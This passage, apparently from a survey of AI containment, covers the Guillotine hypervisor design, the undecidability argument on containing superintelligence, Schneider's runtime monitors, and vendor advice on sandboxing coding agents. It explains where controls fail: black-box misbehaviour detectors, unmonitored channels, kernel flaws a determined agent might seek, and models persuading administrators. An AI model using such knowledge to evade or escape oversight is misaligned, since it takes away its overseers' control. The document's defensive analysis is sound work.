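On an ordinary processor, a guest and its hypervisor take turns on the same core and leave traces in its caches, from which the guest may learn about the hypervisor. Guillotine gives them separate cores. After startup, model cores run only the model's code, and they have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor cores are connected to the model cores, however, and can pause a model core, read and change its contents, run it one instruction at a time or cut its power. They can also lock its memory settings so that the model can't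 create new executable code.

The model reaches every device through a port, which is a capability for a single device. To use a port, the model writes a request to a small region of shared memory and interrupts a hypervisor core. The hypervisor core examines the request, operates the device itself if the request is reasonable, and puts the result in the shared region. Even the GPUs, which do most of a model's computation, are behind ports. The hardware limits the rate of interrupts so that the model cannot overwhelm the hypervisor with them.

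Mickens and colleagues argue that a model core leaves a hypervisor nothing to trap and emulate, because no instruction on it can reach the hypervisor's state or operate an outside device directly. The 1974 theorem requires the sensitive instructions to be a subset of the privileged ones, so a core with no sensitive instructions meets the condition trivially. Strictly, the sensitive set may not be empty, because the model's software may still have its own supervisor and user modes, with instructions that switch between them. But those modes belong to the model alone, much as Intel's later processors gave each guest its own copy of the flags that POPF changes.

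Guillotine also has six levels of isolation:

| Level | Effect |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its ports under the normal rules |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or keeps more detailed logs |
| Severed | The model loses all its ports, but its cores stay on so that people can inspect them |
| Offline | The system powers down every core and physically disconnects the cables, reversibly |
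| Decapitation | The system also damages the cables, so someone has to replace them |
| Immolation | The system destroys the hardware, for example by fire or flooding |

Seven administrators control the isolation level. Three can agree to tighten it, but relaxing it takes five, which protects against a model that has persuaded a few of them. The hypervisor's software can tighten the level but not relax it. If a hypervisor core and the administrators' console lose contact, the system goes offline.

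On paper, Guillotine provides strong resource control, because the model cannot reach beyond its allotment and the hypervisor can take back a core at any time. Mediation is complete if the hardware has no channels besides the ports, and the model has no address it could use to tamper with the check. Separate caches also remove many of the timing channels that ordinary virtualization leaves open, although the delay before a reply might still leak information. Guillotine gives up equivalence with an ordinary computer, because developers must write the model's software for a special interface.

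The design by Mickens and colleagues is weakest on Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to verify. They want a formally verified hypervisor, which seems feasible because theirs does less than most. But their trusted computing base also includes a detector that decides whether the model is misbehaving, and they treat this detector as a black box. If the detector mistakes a harmful output for a harmless one, the output can leave through an open port even though everything else works as designed.

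The 2025 paper is a proposal and reports no prototype or measurements. Some of the parts exist in other products. For example, Apple's devices lock executable memory in a similar way, and some hardware security modules require several administrators to agree. The paper doesn't show how well the parts would work together, or how much slower a model would be if every GPU request had to pass through a hypervisor core.

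Guillotine would also leave much of a coding agent unisolated. The model usually runs in its provider's data center, while the shell commands run on the user's computer or in a separate cloud sandbox. Guillotine would handle a tool call as another message through a network port, and the machine that carries it out would need its own isolation.

### Is containment undecidable?

Guillotine's detector has to decide whether a model's behavior is dangerous. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no program can do this reliably for a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human.

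They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a function Harm(R, D) that determines whether running program R on input D would harm anyone. Their proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program T and input I, whether T eventually stops when run on I. The proof then goes as follows:

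1. Suppose that Harm always gives the right answer in a finite time.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm that runs T on I and, if T stops, performs a harmful action.
3. Running T has no outside effect, so HaltHarm causes harm exactly when T stops.
4. Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) would therefore reveal whether T stops, for any T and I.
5. Turing proved that this is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

To apply the result to a superintelligence, the paper assumes that the system can run any program on any input and has at least one harmful action available.

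The proof is correct, but it counts an agent as contained only if the control strategy blocks everything harmful and permits everything harmless. A computer with no outputs would fail this test because it also blocks harmless work, though most people would call it contained. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate solutions are possible, with an error rate that could at best be arbitrarily small but never zero.

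The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the proof is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. No procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. The distinction is right, and it is why researchers could verify seL4. CSER also suggests that designers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. That is harder to accept for coding agents, whose job includes writing and running programs nobody has seen before.

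### Stopping a step without predicting the program

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives a better answer for coding agents. It identifies which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping the program when it is about to break one.

Such a monitor can handle HaltHarm without determining whether T will stop. It lets T run. If T never stops, no harm occurs. If T stops, the program attempts its harmful action and the monitor blocks it.

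Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider's *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006) makes precise the contrast between checking a program before it runs and monitoring it as it runs. A check beforehand can enforce only decidable properties, which an algorithm can settle for every program in finite time. A monitor has to look only about one step ahead. One of the paper's examples is a rule against writing to memory cells 0 to 511, which stand for a disk's boot sector. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever write there, because a program could first run an arbitrary computation and write there only if that computation stops, and no algorithm can determine for every computation whether it will stop. But when a program is about to write to cell 300, the monitor only needs to compare 300 with 511.

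The same distinction applies to harnesses. No classifier that reads scripts before they run can judge every one correctly, however intelligent it is, but a kernel that checks each file access as the script runs doesn't have this limitation.

Schneider shows that a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions. Let an execution σ be a sequence of steps, and let A(σ) mean that σ is acceptable.

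- The policy judges each execution separately. A program satisfies it if A(σ) is true for every execution σ that the program can produce.
- Nothing that happens later can repair a violation. If A(τ) is false for a finite execution τ, then A(τσ) is false for every continuation σ.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps. If A(σ) is false, then A is already false for the first i steps of σ, for some i.

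Policies that meet all three are called safety properties. Access control is a safety property, but information flow is not. In the earlier salary example, whether a report leaks the figure depends on what the agent would have written if the salary had been different, and a monitor can observe only the actual run.

A monitor can still prevent a leak by enforcing a stricter rule. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file, for which the monitor only has to record whether a read has occurred. This rule would have protected the salary without analyzing the report's wording, but like the labels described earlier, it would also have blocked harmless reports. Dongol's fence similarly blocks some harmless actions to prevent harmful ones when it removes an agent's tools at the first untrusted read.

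Schneider's result depends on assumptions that a determined agent will test. The monitor must see every relevant step, be able to stop the program, and run where the program can't alter it. Someone must also identify every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Toyoda and colleagues attempted such a list for agents and found 15 paths.

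Hamlen and colleagues later found that the three conditions are not quite enough, because no monitor can enforce some of the policies that meet them. A larger problem in practice is that "cause no harm" doesn't specify which step to block. In the proof about superintelligence, harm is a single labeled operation, which is easy to block, but an agent sends harmful emails with the same operation as useful ones. Schneider's reply therefore works for rules such as "never write outside this directory" or "never pay more than $50", and an owner has to choose rules that prevent most of the harm without making the agent useless.

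### A stronger boundary or a finer policy

An owner with limited time has to decide whether to strengthen the boundary or the rules first, and vendors give different advice.

NVIDIA's Secure Agent Workspace design gives each user's agent a separate virtual machine. NVIDIA accepts a container for a hosted model that only answers requests, but calls containers insufficient for an agent that writes and runs code, because an escape could reach other workloads on the same kernel. For such an agent, NVIDIA sets a single-tenant virtual machine as the minimum and a dedicated physical machine as the strictest option. It regards this isolation as a precondition for its other controls, since an agent that escapes its sandbox also evades them.

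Wang and Zheng argue for policy. Wang works at Multikernel Technologies, the company behind Sandlock. They argue that containers and microVMs are poorly suited to a developer's laptop, where an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. They describe harms such as deleting files, reading an SSH key (a login credential) and sending data to an attacker's server. All of these can happen through ordinary operations while the kernel works correctly, which suggests that a fine-grained policy matters more for most agents than a stronger boundary.

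The best argument for Sandlock concerns tasks that combine private data, untrusted text and outside communication. A single sandbox around such a task has to permit all three, however strong it is. Sandlock can split the task into stages with different permissions. For example, one stage can read the private data without network access, while another contacts an outside service but receives only what the first stage passes to it. Separate virtual machines could do the same, but they would take more work to set up and start more slowly. The owner still has to decide what may pass between the stages.

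Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer, and neither offers data on which kind of failure is more common. NVIDIA gives reasons but no measurements in its guidance, and Wang and Zheng's main results are about speed.

Sandlock and NVIDIA disagree less than they seem to, because they address different kinds of agent. Sandlock's threat model excludes kernel flaws, which is reasonable for an agent that makes mistakes or follows a planted instruction, but a capable, determined agent would look for those flaws. Against that agent, NVIDIA is right to put the virtual machine boundary first, because an agent that controls the kernel can bypass any rules the kernel enforces. NVIDIA also says that an agent inside a virtual machine still needs the other controls.

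The value of a virtual machine also depends on what else is on the host. On a server shared with other customers, an escape could expose all of them, so the virtual machine is worth the overhead even if the agent's own permissions are already narrow. On a personal laptop, the most valuable things may be the project files and credentials the agent works with. A virtual machine that holds these along with the agent does little to protect them, and the owner would gain more by removing credentials the agent doesn't need and limiting where it can send data.
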